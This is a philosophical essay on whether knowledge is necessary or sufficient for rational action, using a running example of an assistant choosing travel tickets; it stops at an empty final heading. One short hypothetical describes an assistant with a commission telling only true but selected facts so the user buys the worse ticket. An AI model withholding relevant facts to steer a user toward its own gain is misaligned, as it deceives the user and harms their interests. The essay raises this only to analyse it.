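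Weinshtock Saadon, in *Knowledge and Action: What Depends on What?*, argues that nobody can consistently hold that knowledge is both necessary and sufficient for rational action. If it is necessary, the driver's ignorance helps explain why she shouldn't wait, but if it is sufficient, the irrationality of waiting helps explain why she doesn't know. Explanations of this kind can't be circular, so one of the two claims must be rejected.

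One could reply that the fine explains both facts separately. Weinshtock Saadon rejects this reply because each claim suggests a direct connection between knowledge and rational action. Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't settle which claim to give up, which depends on how well each claim fits particular cases.

### Acting on a likelihood

A driver looking for a restaurant comes to a fork in the road and thinks the restaurant is more likely to be on the left. The driver has no map or phone, so turning left is rational even though the driver doesn't know the restaurant is there. This seems to show that an agent can rationally act without knowledge.

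Hawthorne and Stanley reply that the driver shouldn't reason from the claim that the restaurant is on the left, but can reason from the claim that it is more likely to be on the left, if the driver knows that. They define a claim's likelihood as how strongly everything the agent knows supports it. The driver's reason doesn't have to be about likelihood. If three of the five people the driver asked pointed left, that fact can be the reason. So young children and animals can also act for reasons under uncertainty, even if they have no concept of chance.

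The difference between "probably" and "certainly" affects what an agent should do. Someone who knows only that rain is likely takes an umbrella on a walk they might cancel if they knew it would rain. If the assistant reasoned from the claim that the meeting will move, it could sensibly book nothing until the client fixed a new date. The user would then have no ticket if the meeting stayed, which has a 30% chance of happening. If the assistant reasons from the 70% chance of a move, it will buy the flexible ticket.

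This reply works less well when the agent doesn't know the likelihoods either. Suppose someone who is 40% confident of rain grabs an umbrella while rushing out, with no time to work out what the evidence supports. Hawthorne and Stanley say this person breaks the norm but has a good excuse, like someone who doesn't stop to sort out inconsistent beliefs during an attack by an axe-murderer. But taking the umbrella seems sensible, not merely excusable. In *Do We Really Need a Knowledge-Based Decision Theory?*, Fassio and Gao cite a similar complaint by Eleonora Cresto, who thinks a person can act on a degree of confidence without knowing any claim about probability.

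The assistant is in a better position because it does not need to know that the chance of a move is exactly 70%. The flexible ticket is cheaper on average whenever that chance is above one third, so the assistant needs to know only that the client has asked for a move and that such requests usually succeed.

### Beliefs that are true by luck

Another objection comes from Gettier cases, in which someone has a justified true belief but is right only by luck. Most philosophers deny that such beliefs are knowledge. In Brown's example, a woman checks a timetable online and plans to catch the 12.20 express. A hacker has replaced the timetable with last season's, but both happen to list the express at 12.20. She doesn't know that there is a 12.20 train, yet planning her lunch around it seems fine.

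Littlejohn's *Must We Act Only on What We Know?* (2009) gives a similar case. Audrey owes Coop ten dollars and pays him while travelling with him through an area full of counterfeit notes. Neither of them knows about the counterfeits, and Audrey's money happens to be genuine. On the usual view, she doesn't know that she has repaid the debt, but Littlejohn can't see what she did wrong by acting on the belief that she would repay it.

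Hawthorne and Stanley could say that both women broke the norm but had an excellent excuse. Brown finds this unconvincing because relying on the timetable seems right, not just forgivable. Brown also describes someone who fails to buy potatoes after reading a shopping list that says they have run out. The children wrote the list as a prank, but the potatoes really have run out. It would be ridiculous for this person to protest, "I didn't know we were out of potatoes, I only had a justified belief."

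Littlejohn also uses the prison guard example to argue against the norm. Suppose George, a real prisoner, tries to escape from a prison where actors dressed as inmates are preparing for a film. The guard hasn't heard about the actors, and believes reasonably and correctly that a prisoner is escaping. Because the guard could so easily have been looking at an actor, this belief isn't knowledge. The order requires the guard to shoot, but the norm forbids acting on the only premise that could justify shooting. Littlejohn regards this as a contradiction. A defender of the norm might answer that the order concerns the shooting while the norm concerns the reasoning. The guard could perhaps reason that the man is very probably an escaping prisoner, but the order doesn't mention people who are only probably prisoners.

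Not all lottery cases support the norm, either. Suppose you set off to meet Hannah and Sarah at the restaurant where they plan to eat. You don't know that Hannah has a lottery ticket and would go somewhere grander if it won. The ticket lost, so your belief about where they will be is true. But its truth depended on the lottery, so if you can't know that a ticket will lose, you can't know where they will be. Littlejohn thinks you can still act on the belief. If so, ignorance alone doesn't explain what was wrong with selling the ticket for a cent.

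Littlejohn proposes that it is appropriate to treat p as a reason in a p-dependent choice if and only if you justifiably believe p and p is true. This principle also handles a case that Hawthorne and Stanley use against appeals to justified belief. A woman whose husband went missing in a war remarries after five years, reasonably believing that he is dead. When he returns, he can complain that she remarried without knowing he was dead. Her belief was false, so Littlejohn's principle also implies that it was inappropriate for her to treat his death as a reason to remarry.

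Littlejohn's principle has more trouble with the original lottery case. Nearly every ticket holder's belief "I will lose" is true and seems well supported, so the principle appears to allow the absurd sale unless there is some reason to deny that the belief is justified. Audi (2018), in *On Intellectualism in the Theory of Action*, also rejects the requirement that reasons be known and defends a pluralistic view of reasons for action.

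These cases make it hard to believe that luck alone can make a true and well-supported premise unfit to act on. They don't weaken the objection to acting on hunches or to treating what is very likely as certain.

### Knowing and still checking

Brown also argues that knowing something isn't always enough to justify acting on it. In one example, a student watches a surgeon examine a patient in the morning and decide to remove the diseased left kidney. That afternoon, with the patient on the operating table, the surgeon stops to read the notes. The student asks a nurse whether the surgeon knows which kidney it is. The nurse says that of course she does, but that she shouldn't operate before checking, given how bad it would be to remove the wrong one. If knowledge were enough, the surgeon could reason that the left kidney is diseased and operate without checking.

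Defenders of the norm could reply, among other things, that the surgeon doesn't know which kidney it is because the stakes are so high. Brown objects that this reply would be circular for anyone who uses the norm to argue that stakes affect knowledge.

They could also say that the surgeon knows which kidney it is but doesn't know that she knows, and that this is why we are uneasy about her relying on it. This draws on Timothy Williamson's argument that any interesting condition, including knowledge, can hold without the agent being able to tell. But Brown points out that Williamson's argument concerns borderline cases, and a careful examination supported by test results doesn't look like one.

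Hawthorne and Stanley suggest that an agent can reason correctly and still reveal a bad disposition, one that would lead to disaster in similar cases where the agent only seems to know. Brown answers that if such cases could easily arise, the agent doesn't have knowledge. If they are very rare, the disposition is no worse than a tendency to cross roads that look clear. This comparison seems unfair to the surgeon's critics. The pedestrian has already looked, but the surgeon hasn't read the notes, and reading one page could prevent a terrible mistake. Skipping such a check is a bad habit, however rare the mistakes are. But what makes the habit bad is also a reason to check in this case, as Brown claimed.

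A better reply, from Weatherson (2024) in *Inquiry*, is that an agent can know something and still have good reason to investigate it. Suppose you weigh some coffee beans on an excellent scale, which reads 24 grams, and then wonder whether the scale still works. You can't check it by noting that the beans weigh 24 grams, even if you know they do. You need to weigh them on another scale, even a slightly worse one, because that could reveal a fault.

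A rule of always checking may also work better than deciding each time whether a check is worthwhile. An inspector who has to make a random visit should make it, even if he inspected the same place a few days ago and knows what he will find. The surgeon could likewise know which kidney is diseased but set that knowledge aside and follow a rule to read the notes.

This explains why hospitals have such rules, but it doesn't fully capture the nurse's worry that the surgeon might remove the wrong kidney. Weatherson (2024) argues in *Knowledge*, another chapter of the same book, that if an agent knows a premise, nobody can fairly criticise them for using it on the grounds that it might be false. If the nurse's criticism is fair, it seems to follow that the surgeon doesn't yet know which kidney to remove, at least for the purpose of operating.

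### Giving known facts probability 1

Some philosophers want to build knowledge into the calculation of expected utility. In a knowledge-based decision theory, as Fassio and Gao describe it, an agent starts with suitable prior probabilities and conditions them on K, everything it knows:

E(option) = U(C₁)·P(S₁ | K) + … + U(Cₙ)·P(Sₙ | K)

As before, C₁ to Cₙ are the option's outcomes in the states S₁ to Sₙ. If the agent knows p, the probability of p given K is 1, so any state in which p is false gets probability 0 and no longer affects the sum.

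One attraction of the knowledge-based theory is that groundless convictions don't make an act rational under it. If someone is completely convinced that Martians are attacking his mind, buying tin foil for protective hats might maximise expected utility given his credences. But he doesn't know that he is under attack, so under the theory his conviction doesn't make the purchase rational.

The drawback is that the theory licenses extreme bets. In one of Brown's examples, Liz knows that she was born in England. Someone offers her a bet that pays £1 if she was, but costs her her home if she wasn't. Suppose her home is worth £300,000, and compare the knowledge-based calculation with one that allows a chance of 1 in 100,000 that she is wrong:

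| | Born in England | Born elsewhere | Expected gain, if the chance of error is 1 in 100,000 | Expected gain, if what she knows has probability 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the bet | £1 | −£300,000 | −£2.00 | £1 |
| Decline | £0 | £0 | £0 | £0 |

The knowledge-based theory implies that Liz should accept the bet, even if it put ten homes at risk, because it gives the loss a probability of zero. It also implies that she should risk £3 to win a tiny fraction of a penny. The surgeon's check is worthless on this theory too, because learning something that already has probability 1 has no value.

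Hawthorne and Stanley point out that other theories face similar problems. Suppose you are certain that you feel cold, and someone offers you a contract. You get a cent if you do feel cold, but ten children die if you don't. If your credence is 1, a theory based on credences also implies that you should accept. The problem therefore counts less against the knowledge-based theory, but it remains unsolved.

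### Repairs for extreme bets

#### Requiring more levels of knowledge

*Decisions and Higher-Order Knowledge* (Schulz 2017) discusses these bets as the prodigality problem and develops a solution that Williamson had also suggested, on which an agent needs higher-order knowledge when the stakes are higher. It may have to know that it knows p, or know that it knows that it knows p, and so on. Liz could then bet a pound on what she merely knows, but would need more levels of knowledge to bet her home.

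Salow's *Iterated Knowledge Isn't Better Knowledge* gives a counterexample to the claim that if you know something, you know that you know it. You count the people in a lecture room and get 350, which is exactly right. You know that you often miscount slightly, so you know only that there are between 345 and 355 people. But for all you know, there are 355. If there were, your count would be off by five, and you would know only that there were at most 360. So you know that there are at most 355 people, but you don't know that you know it.

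You now ask a reliable oracle whether you miscounted by between one and five, and it says you didn't. Together with your count, this answer means there are exactly 350 people. The answer also rules out the possibilities that had stopped you from knowing that you knew there were at most 355, so you now know that you know this, and so on for many more levels.

Suppose you are the fire-safety officer, and the room's limit is 355. The oracle would have given the same answer if there had been 356 people or more, so its answer is no evidence that the room is within the limit. If relying on your count was too risky before the oracle answered, it still is.

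Salow adjusts the case to answer a possible objection, that the oracle's answer undermines your original knowledge because it rules out most of the numbers between 345 and 355. In the adjusted case, the oracle rules out more numbers outside that range. Its answer then raises the probability that the number lies between 345 and 355 from about 91.9% to 94.0%, but the extra levels of knowledge still provide no extra safety.

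The counterexample leaves open whether high stakes require better knowledge in some other sense, such as a belief that would have stayed true in a wider range of circumstances. There are other doubts about counting levels. Gao, in *Against the iterated knowledge account of high-stakes cases*, objects that Williamson's account gives counterintuitive verdicts about what is appropriate for someone in a high-stakes case. Vollet (2023), in *Antiluminosity, Excuses and the Sufficiency of Knowledge for Rational Action*, thinks the account can answer the main objections in the literature, but finds no good explanation of why it should be bad to act without being in a position to know that doing so is appropriate.

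#### Letting the stakes remove knowledge

Hawthorne and Stanley suggest that Liz may know where she was born in ordinary life but lose that knowledge when someone asks her to stake her home on it. The probability that she is right about her birthplace then falls below 1, so she can decline the bet. They admit that this reply doesn't help when she risks £3 to win a fraction of a penny, because so little is at stake. They would have to say that she should accept that bet, though her willingness may reveal a bad disposition. Brown finds it hard to see how a disposition that very rarely costs £3 could be much of a vice.

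#### Asking what an inquiry can take as given

Weatherson's version of pragmatic encroachment doesn't depend on high stakes. He holds that an agent who knows that a possibility doesn't obtain may leave it out of its decision table. Agents have to leave some possibilities out. Someone planning a Super Bowl party can consider each of the 32 teams that might win, but can't sensibly assign a utility to "none of them", because that could mean the league cancelled the game, which would make the party a disaster, or that a new team joined and won, which might make it a triumph.

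Weatherson's main argument for the principle comes from a model in which two ice cream truck owners each choose one of five places to park along a beach. An owner who parks at either end always sells fewer ice creams than they would one place further in. If each owner knows that the other is rational, each can rule out the ends and work out that the middle is best. This reasoning works only if knowing that the other owner won't choose a place is enough to leave that place out of the decision.

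But the example of Anisa shows that some facts can't be taken for granted in every choice. She has read that the Battle of Agincourt was in 1415. She then plays a game with two sentences, "Two plus two is four" in red and "The Battle of Agincourt was in 1415" in blue. She chooses a colour, says whether that sentence is true, and wins $50 if she is right. She should choose red. But if she takes the date as given, she is certain to win by calling the blue sentence true, so she has no reason to prefer red. Weatherson concludes that Anisa knew the date before the game but doesn't know it while she is playing. The same reasoning applies to Liz's small bet, because Liz can't take her birthplace for granted when the odds make even a minute chance of error important.

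Whether an agent can take a fact as given depends on the question it is asking as well as on how certain the fact is. If Anisa wonders how likely her history book is to be wrong about the date of a battle, she can't assume that the date is right. She can still assume that the book says 1415 and that the battle happened, even though some of her assumptions may be less certain than the date. Weatherson compares this to criminal trials, where evidence may be admissible against one defendant but not another.

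Many philosophers find it incredible that an offer to play a game could make someone lose knowledge of medieval history. One could instead say that Anisa still knows the date but shouldn't rely on it here. This means giving up the claim that knowing something is sufficient for acting on it, as Brown does, but the practical advice is much the same. The assistant could take the railway's refund policy for granted when buying one ticket, but should check it before buying a thousand.

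### Whether decision theory needs knowledge

Fassio and Gao doubt that the knowledge-based theory is worth repairing, because they see little reason to adopt it. One of their complaints is that agents often can't use it as a guide. Suppose you remember leaving one chocolate bar in the kitchen and another in the living room, which is slightly nearer. Your partner has eaten the one in the living room, so you know there is a bar in the kitchen but only believe there is one in the living room.

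Suppose that a bar is worth 101 to you, the walk to the kitchen has a disutility of 1, and everything you know makes it 99% likely that the living-room bar is still there. Going to the kitchen has an expected utility of 101 − 1 = 100, compared with 0.99 × 101 = 99.99 for going to the living room. According to the theory, you should go to the kitchen. But your two memories seem equally good to you, so you have no way to tell that you should take the longer walk.

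Another example involves knowledge that an agent can't use in time. Ten miners are trapped together in one of two flooding shafts, A or B, and you have enough sandbags to block only one. All ten survive if you block the right shaft, all ten die if you block the wrong one, and nine survive if you block neither. You know facts that make it 99% likely that the miners are in shaft A, but you don't have time to work that out. On the knowledge-based theory, blocking A saves 9.9 miners on average, so it beats blocking neither. Yet if you can't tell where the miners are, the responsible choice is to block neither. Any agent that knows more than it can process may face the same problem.

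Fassio and Gao also argue that the theory conflicts with the everyday judgments that were supposed to support it. Naoko has one of 10,000 tickets in a lottery with a $4,000 prize, and someone offers her 50 cents for it. The ticket is worth 40 cents on average, so on the knowledge-based theory she should sell. Fassio and Gao think most people would disagree. The example is not very convincing, because Hawthorne and Stanley already accept that it can be right to sell a ticket for more than its expected return. They object only to selling it on the grounds that it will lose.

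A case about punishment is more troubling. Of 100 prisoners in a yard, 99 attack a guard, and nobody can tell which prisoner took no part. Suppose that punishing a guilty prisoner has a value of 1, punishing an innocent one −100, and letting a guilty one go −1. Punishing a randomly chosen prisoner then has an expected value of 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, while letting that prisoner go has an expected value of −0.99. According to the theory, a court should punish the prisoner, but convicting anyone on such evidence seems wrong.

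The knowledge norm doesn't let jurors reason from the premise that the prisoner is guilty, because they don't know that. But they know that the prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty, and Hawthorne and Stanley let agents reason from known likelihoods. Fassio and Gao answer that a known fact can be an acceptable premise without being a good enough reason for a particular act. This seems right, but it means that the knowledge norm alone doesn't protect an innocent prisoner, because jurors must also judge which facts can justify punishment.

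### What an agent may use and what it must use

Hawthorne and Stanley's principles permit an agent to use what it knows but don't require it to. They chose to say that treating known facts as reasons is "appropriate", rather than that agents ought to do it, because they think it would be too demanding to require people to use all their relevant knowledge every time they act.

An assistant could know about the client's request, ignore it, and buy the fixed ticket because it is cheaper. The assistant knows the price is lower, and price is relevant to the choice, so it has broken neither principle, even though the expected loss is 33. In *Knowledge in real-world contexts*, Rich argues that choosing among known facts is the larger problem.

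## Why knowledge alone does not settle what to do

There are arguments that no epistemic norm, however strict, could stop an assistant from ignoring the client's request. Two agents could have the same beliefs, all of them known to be true, and still differ in what they ought to do. These arguments are based on what agents value, what they owe other people, and their freedom to choose which known facts to use.

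### The same beliefs with different values

Suppose that a community-run line sells the fixed ticket and a larger company sells the flexible one. A second user faces the same choice as the first, but thinks that giving the community line some custom is worth 50. We can subtract this from the expected cost of the fixed ticket:

| | First user | Second user |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ticket, before the client's request (0.2 chance of a move) | 78 | 28 |
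| Fixed ticket, after the request (0.7 chance of a move) | 123 | 73 |
| Flexible ticket | 90 | 90 |
| Cost of ignoring the request | 33 | 0 |

The request changes what the first user should buy, but the second user should buy the fixed ticket either way. The request still counts against the fixed ticket for the second user, because it raises the net cost by 45. The second user's choice would change only if the chance of a move were above eight in nine, compared with one in three for the first user. Anyone who values the line's custom at more than 33 can ignore the request at no cost.

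If the two users buy their own tickets, they can agree about everything, including how much each of them values the line, and they should still buy different tickets. A norm that concerns only their beliefs can't explain why. If assistants buy the tickets, their beliefs do differ, because an assistant has to learn its user's values as it learns other facts, and the one buying for the second user believes that its user values the line.

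A more serious objection is that there may be a fact about how much the community line is worth supporting, so that one of the users is wrong. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney (2006), in *Computational Representation of Practical Argument*, side with the philosopher John Searle, who thought that perfectly rational people with perfect information could still disagree about what to do because they may hold different but rationally acceptable values. This is plausible for a taste in railways, but less so for someone who sees nothing wrong with cruelty. So the argument shows that knowing the fares, the dates and the chance of a move is not enough, but it leaves open whether there are facts about value that a better-informed user would know.

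### From "is" to "ought"

Suppose the first user, on taking the job, promised to follow the employer's travel rules, including the ban on flexible tickets. The promise is an ordinary fact, and it matters partly because an employee who breaks the rules may get a reprimand. But even if nobody ever checks the receipts and there is no reprimand, most people would think the user still has a reason to keep the promise.

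The client's request is different because it matters only as evidence about whether the meeting will move. If the user knew for certain that it would, the request would add nothing to the decision. Learning more about the consequences of buying a flexible ticket doesn't make the promise redundant in the same way, because the promise's importance doesn't depend on a prediction.

It is hard to see how an agent could get from the fact that a promise was made to a conclusion about what to do. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume observed that writers on morality move from claims about what is the case to claims about what ought to be without explaining the change. It seemed to him "altogether inconceivable" that the second kind of claim could be deduced from the first. Philosophers now use "Hume's law" to mean that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from purely descriptive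 premises, though they disagree about whether Hume himself held this view.

The thesis needs careful wording, because "The train is late" logically implies "Either the train is late or the user ought to buy the fixed ticket", though this gives the user no guidance. Searle offered a more interesting counterexample. If Jones has promised to pay Smith five dollars, then Jones ought to pay, because to make a promise is to place oneself under an obligation. One can reply that "promised" here both reports what Jones said and accepts that it binds him. A visiting anthropologist could report that Jones said words that his community treats as binding, without agreeing that Jones ought to pay. To get from that report to the obligation, we need the further premise that such words really bind people.

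Hume's gap is partly a matter of logic. Even in easy cases, descriptive facts don't imply what an agent should do without a further premise. For example, the flexible ticket's lower expected cost doesn't imply that the assistant should buy it unless saving the user money is worth doing. Aristotle described this kind of premise as being "of the good". Similarly, we can't deduce much about refunds from premises that never mention them, even though refunds are real. So the gap doesn't show that obligations are illusions or that we can't know about them.

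### What turns a fact into a reason

According to the Humean theory of reasons, what a fact needs is a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on internal and external reasons describes it as the view that someone has a reason to do something only if doing it would serve one of their desires, and that the desire is the source of the reason. (The theory resembles Hume's views, but it is disputed whether he accepted it.) Robertson gives a formula for a closely related view that also covers the role of the fact. Slightly simplified, it is:

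A fact gives an agent a reason to do something only if, given that fact, doing it would serve one of the agent's motives.

This fits the two users well. Both want to save money, and given the client's request, the flexible ticket would help them do that, so the request is a reason for both to buy it. The fact that a community runs the line is a reason only for the second user, who cares about it.

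The Humean theory has more trouble with the promise, because it seems to imply that a user has no reason to keep it unless doing so would serve one of the user's desires. As the encyclopedia entry explains, the theory conflicts with two common assumptions about morality, that there is a reason not to do what is wrong and that some acts are wrong whatever the agent wants. Hitler's genocide, for example, was wrong even if it served his desires. At least one of these three claims must be false. Some philosophers conclude that moral duties vary from person to person, or that all moral claims are false. In 1972 Philippa Foot instead denied that an agent must have a reason to avoid a wrong act. Many others reject the Humean theory.

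#### Williams's argument

The best-known defence of a broadly Humean view comes from Bernard Williams, whose *Internal and external reasons* (1979) begins with the observation that "A has a reason to do this" seems open to two interpretations. According to Harrison and Craig's (1998) encyclopedia entry of the same title, Williams holds that a requirement of justice gives me a reason only if I happen to want to be just, and that even my own distant future gives me reasons only if I care about it.

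On the usual reading, Williams argued that a reason must be able to motivate the agent, and that nothing can motivate an agent without a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that "able to" seems to change meaning between these steps. A reason would plausibly motivate a rational or virtuous agent. But people may lack a desire because they are irrational or vicious, so we cannot infer from this what desires they actually have.

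Another reading avoids the problem by treating a reason as whatever would explain what the agent did after deliberating well. In Williams's example, Owen Wingrave's family has a tradition of military service. Owen might come to believe that this tradition is a reason to enlist, and the belief might even move him to do so. But if the tradition itself engages none of his desires or dispositions, it can't explain his enlisting, so on this view his belief is false. An opponent can answer that a reason explains why an act is worth doing, which is different from explaining why somebody would do it.

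#### Anti-Humean accounts

Anti-Humeans often explain motivation by reasons, rather than reasons by desires. Thomas Nagel argued that a reason can motivate a person to act without coming from a desire. Christine Korsgaard ties reasons to what would motivate a rational agent, one who acts consistently on the general principles that make up her conception of who she is. Michael Smith argued that fully informed people who resolved the conflicts among their desires would all end up wanting the same things. Richard Joyce doubts this because what people end up wanting seems to depend on what they wanted at the start.

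Accounts that appeal to an ideally rational agent also have trouble with an example that Smith credits to Gary Watson. A squash player has just lost and is so angry that he might hit the winner in the face with his racquet if he crossed the court to shake hands. He has a good reason to stay where he is. If he were fully rational, he would not be so angry and would no longer have that reason.

Anti-Humeans can also appeal to reasons for belief. A husband who has evidence that his wife is having an affair has a reason to believe it, however much he wants it to be false. If reasons for belief don't depend on what we want, it seems arbitrary to insist that reasons for action do. A Humean can reply that belief aims at truth, while action aims at satisfying some desire.

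Whichever side of this debate is right, acting on the promise takes more than meeting a standard for belief. A Humean thinks the user must have a desire that keeping the promise would serve, and Korsgaard thinks the user must be an agent who acts on certain principles. An anti-Humean could insist that we know promises ought to be kept, and that any rational person who knows this will be moved by it. But such a person is moved partly by their practical rationality, and someone can meet every standard for belief and still suffer from weakness of will.

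### Writing obligations into utilities

A consequentialist, who judges acts by how good their outcomes are, can reply that expected utility theory already has room for the promise, because we can enter breaking it as a penalty, D. The flexible ticket now costs 90 + D, so the fixed ticket is better whenever:

D > 90q − 30

Again, q is the chance that the meeting will move. At q = 0.7, the user should keep the promise if D is more than 33. If D is 40, the user should break it only when q is above about 0.78. If D is 70, the user should keep it even if the meeting is certain to move.

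Most people think a minor promise can give way when keeping it would be burdensome enough, and a finite penalty represents that. It can also account for doubt about whether an obligation still applies. If there is an even chance that the employer has dropped the rule, the expected penalty for breaking it is half of D.

A strict obligation is harder to represent. If all the fares tripled, the flexible ticket would save 180 when the meeting was certain to move, and a penalty of 70 would no longer outweigh the saving. If we made the penalty infinite, any act with even a tiny chance of breaking the promise would have an infinite expected cost, and the user should pay any finite price to avoid that chance.

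The penalty also treats broken promises as bad outcomes to reduce, so the sum would favour the user breaking one promise to stop two colleagues from breaking theirs. But a promise seems to bind its maker to keep it, not to minimise promise-breaking in general. The consequentialist can respond by counting only the user's own promises, and by adding a condition that the user may not break one today to avoid breaking two next year. With enough such adjustments, the utilities could probably reproduce almost any set of obligations, but we would have to know the obligations before we could write down the utilities.

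Atkinson and colleagues quote Searle making a similar point about preferences. He thought that practical reasoning typically produces preferences, so they could not be its universal starting point. The user may have no value for D until the choice comes up, and may find one only by thinking about how seriously to take the promise. In some cases there may be no agreed value to find. Thomason gives the example of a factory scheduler who has to meet order dates while keeping the machines busy and avoiding disruption. The sales staff care most about the dates and the production managers about the machines, and it isn't clear that any single utility function could reconcile these priorities.

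It also matters what the number represents. Thomason describes a National Society of Professional Engineers case in which a senior highway official wants to join a private firm. State law makes such officials wait a year before working for firms that do business with the department. In Thomason's telling, the official's lawyer warns that he will almost certainly be prosecuted if he takes the job, but that he could probably work for the firm as a consultant without being convicted. He does so for a similar salary. The society's ethics board judged his conduct unethical. The official may have included his ethical values in the calculation, but Thomason notes that he clearly didn't treat ethical prohibitions as overriding constraints. If he had considered only the chance of prosecution, he would have treated the law merely as a prediction of what would happen to him.

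Even if the consequentialist is right, the reply supports the claim that epistemic norms don't settle what to do, because the penalty D is a utility, not a probability, and no evidence about the fares or the meeting determines how large it should be.

### Choosing which known facts to use

Rich's story of Esther and Frana shows how people can go wrong without saying anything false. Esther wants to see a film on Saturday, while Frana wants a picnic because the sun is out for the first time in ages. Esther says next weekend will be sunny too, and Frana objects that Esther doesn't know that. Neither mentions that they promised to prepare food for their friend Gengis's birthday party, because they don't feel like doing it.

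The knowledge norm rules out relying on Esther's invented forecast, but it does not require the friends to consider the promise they left out. They could drop the forecast, choose between the film and the picnic using only facts they know, and still let Gengis down.

Rich thinks selecting which known facts to act on is a bigger open problem than uncertainty, because people can base a decision on what they know about the uncertainty. Scientists who don't know exactly how far the sea will rise can still report a known range and the most likely figure. Selection is harder because people know so much. A government could judge a tax by its effect on national income or on people's happiness, and once it has decided which facts count, the rest of the decision may be trivial.

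Nobody has measured how many bad decisions come from selection and how many from uncertainty, so it is hard to tell whether selection is the bigger problem. Uncertainty also remains a problem, as the extreme bets show. But Rich is right that changing the epistemic standard would not help with selection. Esther and Frana could leave out the promise just as easily if the norm required certainty, or if they used probabilities instead of knowledge.

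Agents also can't avoid selecting among the facts they know, and doing so can help them. Rich cites work by José Luis Bermúdez on how people frame their choices. Someone trying to resist junk food may do better by thinking of eating broccoli as a way to stay healthy than as missing a treat. We need a way to tell good selections from bad ones.

#### The advantage of knowing more

People who know more than others gain power by choosing which facts to mention. In another of Rich's examples, two people are deciding what to order for dinner, and one of them knows much more about nutrition. This person can praise the healthy ingredients in their own favourite dishes and point out the drawbacks of the other person's, while leaving out facts that would balance the comparison. They then order a meal on the basis of real knowledge, but the less informed person may have lost out. Rich has the same worry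 about scientists who advise governments, since an expert on biodiversity need not be an expert on what matters morally.

An assistant could use the same advantage. Suppose it earns a commission on fixed tickets. It tells the user, truthfully, that the fixed ticket is 30 cheaper and that only one in five of the user's meetings moves. On those facts the fixed ticket is the better buy, so the user agrees to it. But the assistant has withheld the client's request, which makes the flexible ticket best. The user could check both statements and would find them true.

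### Whether a choice can survive criticism

Rich doubts that anyone can state in general which facts a person should use, and suggests looking instead at how people reach their decisions. She proposes, roughly, that a choice is not a good one if other people can be expected to criticise it and the agent couldn't defend it well given what the agent knows. If Esther and Frana choose the picnic, anyone who knows about the party can remind them that they promised to cook and can't do both. They know this is true and have no good answer.

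Atkinson and colleagues developed a more detailed way to criticise a choice, building on work by the philosopher Douglas Walton. They write an argument for an action in a standard form, which would look like this for Frana's picnic:

| Part of the argument | The picnic |
|---|---|
| In these circumstances | It is sunny and the friends are free on Saturday |
| we should perform this action | Have a picnic |
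| to achieve new circumstances | The friends spend the afternoon outdoors |
| which will realise a goal | They enjoy the sun while it lasts |
| which will promote a value | Pleasure |

Distinguishing goals from values is useful because the alternatives to a plan depend on which one matters. In one example, someone in Liverpool plans to take a train to London to say goodbye to a friend who is moving to Australia. If the aim is to be in London, driving would do as well. If it is to see the friend, they could meet at the airport. If what matters is the friendship, a telephone call and an apology might be enough.

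The argument creates only a presumption in favour of the action, which critics can test with sixteen questions. Several of them apply to the picnic:

| Critical question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Are the circumstances as described? | The friends haven't checked the forecast, and they aren't really free |
| Is there another way to promote the same value? | They could see the film |
| Does the action have a side effect that harms another value? | Gengis may be hurt |
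| Does the action rule out another action that would promote another value? | They can't also cook for the party |

The last question fits the promise best. Formally, the objection holds if another action would promote a different value and the agent cannot do both.

#### What the questions leave out

Atkinson and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme leaves out obligations, moral arguments and uncertainty about consequences. In the picnic example, cooking therefore counts as a way to promote friendship, just as it would if Esther and Frana had never promised to do it. Adding promise-keeping to the list of values would repeat the consequentialist's strategy and face the same difficulties.

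The questions also don't settle how much each value matters. In the method Atkinson and colleagues use to weigh arguments, an objection fails if the argument it attacks promotes a value the agent ranks above the one behind the objection. If Frana cares more about pleasure than about friendship, an objection to her picnic based on friendship fails. So whether a choice can withstand criticism depends on whose ranking of values the critics have to accept, which the agent's knowledge doesn't determine.

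But criticism can make a disagreement about values irrelevant. Atkinson and colleagues illustrate this with three software agents choosing a treatment for a patient at risk of blood clots. One suggests aspirin. Another points out that the patient has a history of gastritis, so aspirin could cause dangerous acidity unless a protective drug is available. The alternative treatment is expensive, so the agents have to decide whether safety matters more than cost. Then the third agent reports that the protective drug is available, which makes aspirin the best choice whichever value they rank higher. No single agent had all the facts, and they found the answer because each could object to the others' proposals.

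#### Whether the critics inherit the relevance problem

A critic who asks whether the picnic rules out something better still has to think of cooking for the party. The question doesn't indicate where to look, and if Esther and Frana have forgotten the promise, they can honestly answer no. To that extent, the remedy shifts the relevance problem to the critics.

Passing it on to critics can still help. Recognising that a promise matters once somebody mentions it is much easier than finding it among everything one knows, and only one critic has to think of it. Critics also have different interests. Rich draws on Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who argue that people are good at finding reasons for what they already favour and bad at finding reasons against it. So Gengis is quite likely to remember who promised to cook, even though Esther and Frana are poor judges of their own plans.

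The remedy is weakest when the critics know less than the agent, as they do in Rich's example about nutrition. The person who loses out over dinner can't raise the missing facts, because only the other person knows them. Imagining a critic who knows everything the agent knows would bring back the original problem, because we would have to search all of the agent's knowledge to work out what the critic would object to. Rich's example of the promise doesn't require such a search, since the promise is an obvious fact that both friends know. A test limited to such facts is usable, but it will miss facts whose relevance is not obvious.

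Rich reports a finding, discussed by Mercier and Sperber, that people who expect to have to justify a choice tend to pick one that is easy to justify, even if it is worse. An assistant that expected questions about every purchase might always buy the cheapest ticket, because a low price needs little explanation.

Atkinson and colleagues built a program for two people to argue in this way, but users had to understand the underlying theory to find the right objection, and an uncooperative user could stall the discussion. Their second program, an online forum for political debate, was easier to use because it led people through a justification and let them disagree at selected points. But the designers had to select those points in advance, so they took on part of the problem of deciding what was relevant.

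Standard questions work best for mistakes that people can anticipate. If the user asks whether the meeting is still on the same day, the assistant will probably mention the client's request. It is less likely to mention the employer's ban unless the user asks whether the purchase would break any rules, and a user who doesn't already suspect a ban may not think to ask.

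## Reasons that exclude or alter other reasons

Suppose somebody does ask whether the purchase would break any rules, and the assistant remembers the employer's ban on flexible tickets. It still has to work out how the ban affects the choice. On the simplest view, the ban weighs against the flexible ticket, the expected saving of 33 weighs in favour of it, and the weightier reason wins. Some philosophers think that reasons can also interact in other ways. One reason may rule out acting on another, however weighty the other is. A fact may also strengthen, weaken or remove a reason without being a reason itself. If so, an agent can be right to set aside a known fact that would otherwise have changed its choice.

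### Raz's three cases

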